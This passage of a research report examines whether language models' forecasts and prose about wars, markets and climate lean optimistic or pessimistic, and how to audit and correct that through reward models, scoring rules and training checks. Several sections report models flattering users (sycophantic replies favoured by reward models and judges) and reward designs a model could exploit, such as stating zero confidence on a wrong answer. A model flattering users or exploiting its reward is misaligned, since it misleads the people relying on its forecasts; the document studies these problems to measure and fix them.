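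Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and the results for individual countries support this. GPT-4o predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Myanmar, Haiti, Mali and Sudan, but missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia and all eight in Lebanon. A simple statistical model that used recent deaths and events, but not the country's identity, did better overall than either language model. That comparison is uneven because the language models had no recent figures.

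In a second round, Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months. The models became worse at identifying the cases in which violence escalated. When GPT-4o predicted escalation, it was right only about 16% of the time, which is worse than chance because 20% of all cases escalated. But the number of predicted escalations fell to about 154 for GPT-4o and 201 for Llama, much closer to the true 132, and the signed errors shrank to about +3 and +10 points. The extra figures removed most of the pessimism but made the forecasts less useful, so a model can have a small signed error and still forecast badly.

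The evidence for pessimism has limits. Nemkova didn't ask about falling violence, and a model that overrates every kind of change, or leans towards "yes", would also predict too many escalations. Llama may have answered a different question, such as whether the country was at war. The test period, 2020 to early 2026, also overlaps with both models' training data, so memory may have helped with some answers.

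*Invisible Conflicts*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, appears to be another version of the same work. It uses the same 22 countries and the same two models, and reports the same ratio between the most and least covered conflicts, though its results differ somewhat. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Bullish replies to investors

The clearest sign of a lean towards optimism comes from finance. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) collected posts from a Reddit forum where amateur investors argue for or against particular shares. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, reply to each post, then compared its replies with human replies across 15,206 posts.

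A reply counted as more bullish the more it raised a language model's estimate of the probability that the share price would rise. The model was asked whether the share was more likely to go up or down, first with only the post and then with the reply attached. The average human reply lowered the probability of a rise by about 23 points and the average AI reply raised it by 3, a gap of about 26 points.

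Agreement with the user can't explain all of this, because Mistral's replies to bearish posts, which argue that a share will fall, were still 13 points more bullish than the human replies. When Balasubramaniam and colleagues began the prompt with "You are a professional investor", the overall gap shrank by only about 14%.

The researchers also compared the chat model with its own base model. This time they used the base model to measure how bullish the replies were, which produced smaller gaps throughout. The chat model's replies were 10.8 points more bullish than the human ones, and the base model's were 2.2 points more bullish. When the researchers used the chat model to measure, the base model's replies also scored well above the human ones. The chat model was more bullish than the base model in every version of the test, which fits the hypothesis that post-training adds optimism. But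 the researchers say they can't separate the effects of imitation training, preference training and the chat format.

It is less clear that the optimism was unwarranted. The AI was compared with people on a forum known for mockery, who may be too negative. Higher readings after an AI reply tended to precede higher returns over the next one to five days, though not in every part of the sample. The replies therefore kept some useful information about which shares would do better, but they could have ranked shares correctly and still overrated them all. The readings also came from Mistral models, which may rate Mistral's own prose as more bullish than a human investor would.

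### How well models forecast now

The best AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In late 2025, superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

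Others dispute how much this means. Good Judgment, a company that runs a team of superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the gap. The institute lists the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of top human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four of the platform's quarterly comparisons between 2024 and 2025. Individual bots were still behind in May 2026.

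Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives systems the current market price on its market questions. By August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. A system that stays close to the price takes on any optimism or pessimism the traders have, so its score is weak evidence of the model's own.

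High accuracy limits how far forecasts can lean toward hopeful outcomes, but not tightly. A calibrated forecaster who shifted every probability 13 points in the hopeful direction would lose 0.017, which was the superforecasters' lead in 2025. A 5-point shift would lose only 0.0025, which would be easy to miss among systems whose margins of error overlap. The leading systems also do more than an ordinary chatbot does when someone asks it about a war. Cassi's system searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models, so an ordinary chatbot's answer may lean further.

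Results by subject don't show whether models are too optimistic either. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 in each of six subjects. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.14 in geopolitics and 0.26 in finance, but the paper doesn't separate questions with good outcomes from those with bad ones.

Its figures for GPT-4.1 on the geopolitics questions are inconsistent. The model gave the right yes-or-no answer to 88% of them but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model answers "yes" when its probability is above 50% and "no" otherwise, each right answer scores at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. GPT-4.1 probably sometimes reported its confidence in its own answer, while the formula treated the number as the probability of a "yes". A confident "no" to a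 war would then count as a confident forecast of war, and the signed error would point the wrong way.

Karkar and Chopra also describe cases where adding news articles to the questions made correct forecasts wrong. In one case, a model rated it unlikely that the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,050 by a certain date, but reversed its forecast when given articles about record highs. In another, a model rated it unlikely that American tariffs on China would exceed 150%, but reversed its forecast when given headlines saying the rise was likely. The first error was towards good news for investors and the second towards bad news for trade, but both were towards change, the opposite of status quo bias. Karkar and Chopra chose these examples, so they don't show how common either error is.

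### Climate, poverty and the missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models' forecasts of climate targets, poverty rates or recessions are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Forecasts of annual emissions, poverty figures and recessions can all be checked soon enough for such a test, though recessions are rare. ForecastBench already draws questions from a database of armed conflict and from the Federal Reserve's economic data. Researchers could label each outcome as good, bad or neutral, and as a change or a continuation, then calculate whether existing forecasts gave each kind of outcome too high or too low a probability.

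None of the results so far links the direction of forecasting errors to preference training. The conflict studies and ForecastBench tested finished systems but not their base models. The investor study included a base model, but it measured how hopeful the replies were, not how often they were right.

One result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. In the seven neglected countries, the finished Llama model predicted escalation all 210 times. No earlier version could have predicted it more often, so post-training can't have made those answers more hopeful. Post-training could still have lowered the probability Llama assigned to escalation, for example from 95% to 70%, and a yes-or-no question would not have shown the change.

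## Detecting unwarranted optimism in written answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about the climate get a few paragraphs with no numbers. Researchers can still check these answers for unwarranted optimism by estimating the probability a reader would infer from the text and comparing it with the probability the evidence supports.

Suppose a user asks, "Can warming still be held to 1.5°C?" and a chatbot gives the following reply, which is invented but uses real figures.

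> Yes, the 1.5°C goal is still within reach, though it will take serious effort. Solar and wind power have grown faster than almost anyone predicted, and 63 countries have cut their emissions over the past decade. With rapid action, it is possible to keep warming to 1.5°C.

### Fixing the reference answer

The auditor should settle the reference answer before reading any replies. The best current source is the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report, published on 21 October 2026. Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces much of its summary. According to UNEP, it is no longer possible to limit warming to 1.5°C with an overshoot of less than 0.1°C. In the most ambitious scenario still available, warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That scenario needs emissions to fall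 45% below 2025 levels by 2035, while governments' new pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

The user's question could therefore mean at least three things, each with its own reference answer.

| What the user may be asking | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Will warming stay at or very near 1.5°C throughout? | No (about 0%) |
| Will it return to 1.5°C by 2100 if governments follow the most ambitious scenario? | About 50% |
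| Will it return to 1.5°C by 2100? | Well below 50% |

The unconditional chance of a return depends mostly on whether governments will cut emissions three or four times as much as they have pledged. Suppose experts put the chance of such cuts at 5% to 20% (an invented range), and a return is very unlikely without them. The reference range is then roughly 3% to 10%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the other obvious source, is out of date on this point. In 2023 it judged that warming was "more likely than not" (defined as a chance above 50%) to reach 1.5°C in the near term. UNEP now treats a larger overshoot as unavoidable, and its new scenarios replace the ones the IPCC used.

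### From phrases to probabilities

Next, the auditor lists every claim about prospects, including any conditions on it. The invented reply contains two such claims, that the goal is "within reach" and that keeping to 1.5°C is "possible" with rapid action. The sentence about solar power and the 63 countries describes the past, so the auditor puts it on a separate list.

Each phrase then needs a range of probabilities. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median readings from an earlier survey, in which "likely" meant 70%, "unlikely" 20% and "little chance" 10%, with spreads of 11 to 15 points. "Possible" is much vaguer. People use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt.

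That survey doesn't include "within reach", and a table of phrases wouldn't show how readers would interpret it in a given answer, because context changes how people read such phrases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the event was more common or its consequences were more severe. Readers also differ by country. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a study in which German accountants gave lower values than American accountants to the probability phrases in international accounting standards. Some writers also use fixed definitions. On the IPCC's scale, which the climate news site Carbon Brief reproduces, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%.

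The safest method is to show people the whole reply and ask what probability it implies for each outcome. Suppose the median reader of the invented reply says 40% for staying at 1.5°C throughout, 45% for a return by 2100, and 55% for a return if governments follow the most ambitious scenario. The reply is 40 points too optimistic about avoiding an overshoot and at least 35 points too optimistic about a return, but only five points too high on the conditional question, which is within a reasonable margin of error. A similarly hopeful reply could have been accurate if it had stated the condition clearly and said that warming would overshoot 1.5°C.

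### Omissions, emphasis and tone

A reply can mislead even if every claim in it is true. For example, it could say that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, but omit that 124 countries increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes, four times as much.

To measure omissions, the auditor can list equal numbers of encouraging and discouraging facts from the reference source in advance, then record which ones each reply includes. If the list had only discouraging facts, a reply that left them out because it was short would look biased. The auditor needs to measure emphasis separately, for example by recording the share of words spent on good news and whether the reply opens or closes with it.

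The table compares the invented reply with *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (Global Issues, 2026), a real news story about the UNEP report. The story first appeared on UN News.

| | Invented reply | News story |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot is unavoidable | Denied | Stated |
| 2.8°C of warming under current policies | Omitted | Stated |
| About a 50% chance of return at best | Omitted | Omitted |
| Need to remove CO2 from the air | Omitted | Omitted |
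| Growth of renewable energy | Stated | Stated |
| Framing | Hopeful | Hopeful, with warnings |

The story and the invented reply are both hopeful, but only the reply gets the overshoot wrong. A single optimism score would hide this difference. The story's omissions still matter. It quotes UNEP's director as saying that a return to 1.5°C "is possible", and readers may not realise that this means an even chance under the best scenario.

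The auditor should have a separate grader label the tone as cheerful, neutral or gloomy without judging the facts, much as Arena did with its chatbot replies. To test whether framing affects the probability that readers infer, the auditor can show some people the full reply and others only the extracted claims. If the first group infers 45% and the second 35%, the rest of the reply has added ten percentage points.

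### Calibration measured in readers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a model's prose as calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. This definition lets researchers score a paragraph using the mathematics of probability forecasts, even when the paragraph contains several claims and no numbers.

Band and colleagues also trained a model to write paragraphs that convey how confident it is in each claim. They had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same subject, and a larger model merged them into one, stating each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it appeared. They trained Llama to imitate these summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a small network standing in for the reader. After each new paragraph, the network gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related trivia question,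 and the reward was the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. The reward is −0.11 for a probability of 90% and −2.30 for 10%, so the model is penalized most when its paragraph makes the reader confident in a wrong answer.

The resulting paragraphs included phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Human and simulated readers of these paragraphs were much better calibrated than readers of paragraphs from a version trained only to be factually correct, and were about as accurate or more so. The gains carried over to science questions and to biographies of 500 people, although Llama had been trained only on trivia.

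For the biographies, Band and colleagues used a procedure close to the audit described here. Claude 2 split each text into claims, removed the subjective ones and turned expressions of confidence into probabilities using a short table from a human study. However, the claims were about settled facts. They also reported calibration error, which doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so an audit for optimism would need signed error as well.

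*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) deals with answers that are only partly right. It gives each answer a probability for every level of correctness, instead of marking it right or wrong, and compares these probabilities with the model's confidence in each level. This method would suit a reply that is right about solar power and wrong about the overshoot.

Later work tested whether models use these phrases to mean what people mean by them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the values people give to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They prompted models to use such phrases while answering test questions, then checked whether the phrases that people read as doubtful went with wrong answers. GPT-4o's phrases identified its errors better than two standard statistical methods did on one set of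 science questions, but worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems.

Duan and colleagues learned a separate value for each phrase from how often a model's answers were right when it used that phrase. An audit could compare this value with the one people assign to the phrase. If people read a model's "likely" as 70%, but the good outcomes it calls likely happen only half the time, readers will be 20 points too optimistic about those outcomes. The auditor should also check bad outcomes, because a model that overstates their likelihood just as much is overconfident rather than optimistic.

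### Consistency without a reference

Even when no reference answer exists, an auditor can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the rule Skew depends on. Others cover reworded questions, combined events and conditional probabilities.

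They score each failure by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives an event the probability *a* and its opposite the probability *b*, the score is:

violation = −2 × ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The score is zero when the two probabilities, *a* and *b*, add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failure. The sum of 1% and 89% is also ten points away from 100%, but that pair scores about 0.057. This heavier penalty is useful for outcomes like avoiding an overshoot, where the right answer is close to zero.

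Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, most of them on 5,000 groups of related questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed the check on opposites in 58% of cases when the questions came from forecasting sites and in 52% when they were written from news articles. It failed the check on reworded questions almost as often.

Failures on one check of conditional probabilities also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions, so less consistent models tended to forecast worse. But the check on opposites is a poor guide to accuracy, because its correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

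For the climate question, the most useful check splits the forecast by what governments do:

P(return) = P(cuts) × P(return if cuts) + P(no cuts) × P(return if no cuts)

Suppose a model's reply implies a 45% chance that warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100. When the auditor asks for the probabilities behind this figure, the model gives a 10% chance that governments make the required cuts, a 50% chance of a return if they do and a 1% chance if they don't. These estimates imply an overall chance of 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 6%, which is 39 percentage points lower than the chance implied by the reply.

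A consistently optimistic model would pass the check. It could, for example, put the chance of the cuts at 60% and the chance of a return at 30%. The check would still show that the optimism lies in the forecast of government action, which the auditor can compare with the pledges. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

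### Finding the responsible stage

An audit of a finished chatbot can show unwarranted optimism but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers can put the same questions to checkpoints from each stage of training. The graders shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote which answer. A base model needs a few sample questions and answers in its prompt to show it the task, so every checkpoint should get the same samples. The samples should include as many problems with good prospects as with bad ones, because a base model is likely to copy their level of optimism.

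The table uses invented figures to show how the results would bear on the hypothesis. Each figure is the average chance that readers infer minus the reference chance, in percentage points.

| Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Most likely source of the optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +4 | +15 | Preference training |
| +3 | +14 | +15 | Example answers |
| +14 | +15 | +14 | The base model's text |
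| +14 | +15 | +5 | The base model's text, which preference training partly corrects |

Existing experiments show that training on rewards can make a model's claims more or less reliable. The shop chatbot's false claims became much more common during preference training, but Band and colleagues' model became better calibrated during reinforcement learning than it had been after imitation. The chatbot's reward came from a judge of immediate satisfaction, while the other model's came from the accuracy of a reader's forecast.

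A comparison of two checkpoints needs enough questions to detect a realistic change. For paired questions, where both checkpoints answer each one, the number needed is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The standard deviation describes how much the difference between the two checkpoints varies from question to question. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a shift of 5 points, the formula gives about 126 questions. Detecting a shift of 2.5 points would take about 500.

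Giving every checkpoint the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. If the researchers gave each checkpoint different questions, and the scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, they would need about 565 questions per checkpoint, rather than 126, to detect the 5-point shift. The 126 questions must also be about different problems, because 126 rewordings of the 1.5°C question would only measure the model's optimism about that one problem.

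### Testing a reward model with matched pairs

Researchers can test more directly what training encourages by having a reward model score the same two kinds of matched pairs that would separate human raters' preferences. In the framing pair, one answer would begin and end with the growth of renewable energy, and the other with the gap between pledges and required cuts. In the claims pair, one answer would put the chance of a return under the most ambitious scenario at 80%, and the other at 50%.

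There should also be a version that puts that chance at 20%. Without it, researchers couldn't tell a taste for hope from indifference to accuracy. These are the possible patterns, with invented scores:

| Reward for "20%" | Reward for "50%" | Reward for "80%" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Favours the accurate answer |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Favours hope |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Favours gloom |
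| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Ignores the number |

If the reward model gives hopeful framing a higher score but its score doesn't depend on the number, preference training will encourage hopeful framing without directly rewarding unwarranted optimism. Several people should write the pairs. The answers in each pair should be the same length, because reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores.

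Direct preference optimisation leaves no reward model to score the pairs, but researchers can run nearly the same test with the checkpoints from before and after this stage. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best solution gives the difference in reward between answers A and B to the same prompt:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = β × [ln(new(A) ÷ old(A)) − ln(new(B) ÷ old(B))]

If training made the hopeful answer 3 times as likely and the sober answer 1.5 times as likely, the difference is β × ln 2, which is positive, so training favoured the hopeful answer. Like the formula, this result assumes that training came close to the best solution.

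The closest existing evidence is Shapira and colleagues' test of agreement with users' mistakes, in which reward models scored the mistake higher on some prompts and the correction higher on others. If reward models' preference for hopeful answers varies similarly, the average over all pairs could hide a strong preference on some subjects, so researchers should report results for war, inequality and climate change separately.

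### Where an audit can go wrong

Human graders are expensive, so most auditors will want a language model to grade the answers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 probability words and compared the answers with results from 20 human studies. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. On average, they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

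Such a grader would score "a return to 1.5°C is possible" as 14 points more hopeful than people do, and "a collapse of the ice sheets is possible" as 14 points more alarming. An audit of only good outcomes would therefore exaggerate a model's optimism, but the errors would largely cancel in an audit with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes.

A grader's own beliefs can also affect how it interprets expressions of uncertainty. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) used statements such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought rain was. Ninety-four people answered for 14 phrases such as "unlikely". According to a summary by Petridis and colleagues, models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the claim it described, and this effect was much larger than in people.

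An optimistic grader that translates phrases into numbers will make hopeful answers look even more hopeful. If the auditor asks it whether an answer is too optimistic, it may not flag the problem. It is safer for the auditor to have the grader extract the claims, then get the numbers from human readers and compare them with a fixed reference. Grading claims for validity first, as the Meta study of sycophancy did, helps for the same reason. The auditor can also test the grader by mixing in answers with a known degree of optimism.

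Reference answers can also be disputed. UNEP writes that countries can keep the Paris Agreement's goals "within reach", the same phrase used in the invented reply, but it does so after ruling out a path without overshoot. The UN's information centre for Western Europe said in the headline of its article on the same report, *Climate* (2026), that the 1.5°C goal is "no longer viable". In an earlier report that September, UNEP had called a reversal of warming "theoretically possible", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the September report paid too little attention to solutions.

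Most of this disagreement is about framing and shouldn't affect the score for claims, but some figures change too. Argus Media reports that UNEP's September estimate of warming under current policies was 2.6°C, 0.2°C lower than in October. Reference answers also go out of date. In 2025 UNEP answered a question about keeping warming below 1.5°C with "Technically, yes", adding that the odds were slim. A model trained on text from that year might repeat this simply because it was the current answer then. The auditor should either use the reference that was current when the model's training text ended or include the new report in the prompt.

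Finally, an answer may be hopeful because of how the user worded the prompt. A user who asks "Can warming still be held to 1.5°C?" wants to know what is possible, while one who asks "Will warming be held to 1.5°C?" wants a forecast. An audit should include both questions, along with an opposite version such as "Has the world missed its chance to hold warming to 1.5°C?", to check whether the model tends to say yes. It should group requests for solutions or an encouraging speech separately, and hopeful framing in those answers shouldn't count against the model because the user asked for it. But saying that the world can still avoid overshooting 1.5°C is an error whatever the prompt.

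## Correcting optimism without producing pessimism

A developer whose audit finds unwarranted optimism can change the training data, the reward, the model's internal activity or the prompt, but any of these changes can overcorrect. Suppose a model's forecasts of peace are 30 points too high for civil wars older than ten years and 10 points too high for an equal number of newer ones. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast brings the average error to zero, but leaves the forecasts 10 points too high for the older wars and 10 points too low for the newer ones. Forecasts that are too low can lead a displaced family to give up its house at home, which is as serious a mistake as giving up its lease abroad too early because the forecasts were too high.

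Correcting a model also requires an outside standard for judging its estimates. Cho and Koshiyama write that correcting a pessimistic model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 means raising only its estimates for good outcomes, but their invented scenarios can't show that those estimates are too low.

Researchers have mostly tested the available repairs on other faults, such as sycophancy and wordiness, so their results apply to optimism only by analogy.

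### Pairs in which the biased answer loses

The most direct repair is to add preference data in which the answer with the fault is always the rejected one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate a feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

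Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. The tested features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

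Some of this may come from imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the people who rated the original data chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn to favor these features more consistently than the raters did.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

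For sycophancy, the feature closest to optimism, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. The method always weakens a reward model's preference for a feature, so a developer should first check that the preference is too strong.

If the recipe were applied to outlook unchanged, it would add cheerful claims to the losing answers. The reward model might then learn to penalize cheerful wording regardless of the forecast. Better pairs would vary the wording and the forecast probability separately. For example, the pairs could be about a civil war that, based on the evidence, has a 10% chance of ending within a year.

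| Winning answer | Losing answer | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful wording, 10% | Hopeful wording, 30% | An inflated forecast loses |
| Sober wording, 10% | Sober wording, 1% | A forecast that is too low loses |
| Hopeful wording, 10% | Sober wording, 30% | Sober wording doesn't rescue a bad forecast |
| Sober wording, 10% | Hopeful wording, 30% | Hopeful wording doesn't rescue one either |

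If the training set included equal numbers of the last two pairs, the wording would not predict which answer is preferred. The set should also include problems with good prospects, where an answer of 85% is preferred to one of 50%. Otherwise, the reward model may learn to prefer low numbers. The hard part is finding enough questions for which the developer knows the right probability, or at least a defensible range.

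### A penalty can move the problem

Even a successful repair of a reward model can make the assistant worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. They ran this training with four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths.

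| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training with a length penalty made the model's answers shorter, as intended, but also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests the penalty was the cause. This is probably because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

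A penalty on hopeful wording could have similar effects. The model might recover the lost reward by sounding more certain or by agreeing more with the user. For example, it could replace a hopeful but hedged answer with a confident "this war will not end."

The penalty could also fail to correct the forecasts. Suppose a reward model gives an extra 0.2 for hopeful wording and an extra 0.1 for putting the chance of peace at 30% instead of 10%. Before training, the model gives all four combinations of wording and number equally often. By the earlier formula, training at β = 0.1 raises the share of answers that forecast 30% from 50% to 73%. If the developer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every answer with hopeful wording, hopeful and sober wording become equally common again, but the model still forecasts 30% in 73% of its answers. Shapira and colleagues' correction would fail in the same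 way if its detector responded to hopeful wording instead of the forecast.

If hopeful wording and high forecasts usually occurred together in the old model, the penalty would lower the forecasts too, including the justified ones.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers, even one that uses each answer's true quality, can distinguish a successful repair of a reward model from one that has shifted the bias elsewhere or overcorrected it. The trained assistant writes new answers, and these depend partly on the model that training started from. The same repaired reward model can therefore help one assistant and harm another. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their reward models on fixed sets of answers, so this doubt applies to their improvements.

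Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that it had shifted the bias instead of removing it. The researchers recommend trying a repair on at least two starting models, either with a short training run or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Developers should then measure the answers' accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. If the repair targets optimism, they should also measure the signed error for good and for bad outcomes.

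Averages can hide overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the link between an answer's length and its reward. Across five reward models, the average strength of that link fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Yet among answers to the same question, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. A correction for optimism could likewise bring the average error to zero by making a model too pessimistic about climate change while leaving it too optimistic about war.

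### Blunter examples and cynical advice

Changing the preference data won't help much if a model picked up its reassuring manner earlier. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had posted personal problems on Reddit. A language model labelled each reply by whether it comforted or challenged the person, and whether it helped them face the situation and make their own choice. Replies that comforted the person and helped them in this way made up 46.2% of the human replies, but 91.3% to 99.8% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

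They also tested Olmo 3 7B at each stage of its training. The share of constructively comforting replies was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after imitation training, 78.2% after preference training and 74.0% in the finished model. Most of the increase came before preference training began. Optimism may not follow the same pattern, since comforting someone is different from making a forecast, but the result is a reason to check the example answers used in imitation training before rewriting the preference data.

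Kumar and colleagues tried to correct the optimism by training the model on human replies, which are more varied. They did this in three ways, and each made the model more willing to challenge people, but often unconstructively. In situations where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were cynical, meaning they were harsh and offered no way forward. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked these models above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want to hear and for what would help in the longer term.

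Kumar and colleagues got better results with a two-step method. They used the human reply only to decide how comforting or challenging the advice should be. The model wrote several replies, and they trained it on the one closest to the human's approach. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the advice, as judged by another model. The table compares how often the models challenged people when a judge rated a challenge as warranted and when it did not.

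| Training | Challenge when warranted | Challenge when unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human replies | 52.6%–55.5% | 11.5%–14.5% |
| Two-step method | 51.0% | 6.4% |

A second group of 159 people ranked the two-step model above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate appeal. But they also rated its replies slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the automated judges had predicted less harm. Automated checks may therefore miss some of the harm caused by making a model blunter.

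To correct optimism, a developer could first select example answers with an accurate outlook, then improve their wording. Copying the answers of blunt people could replace false hope with contempt.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

With a reward based on outcomes, nobody has to decide in advance whether a model is too hopeful. The reward has to use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

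The table gives the average penalty for three forecasts of a peace that has a 10% chance of happening. Lower is better in every column. For the 10% forecast, the average Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090.

| Forecast of peace | Brier score | Log score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The honest forecast scores best under both proper rules, and the penalty grows as the forecast moves away from it in either direction. The study of the Iran war based its scores on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper rule. It favours the 1% forecast, and would favour 0% even more. A model trained on it would become too pessimistic about an unlikely peace and too optimistic about avoiding an unlikely coup.

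Training on checkable tasks usually gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, *q*, along with its answer, and changed the reward to:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q* = *p*, the average reward is *p*². The model therefore gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately.

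The log score would not work in this formula. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state zero confidence, and earn 0.

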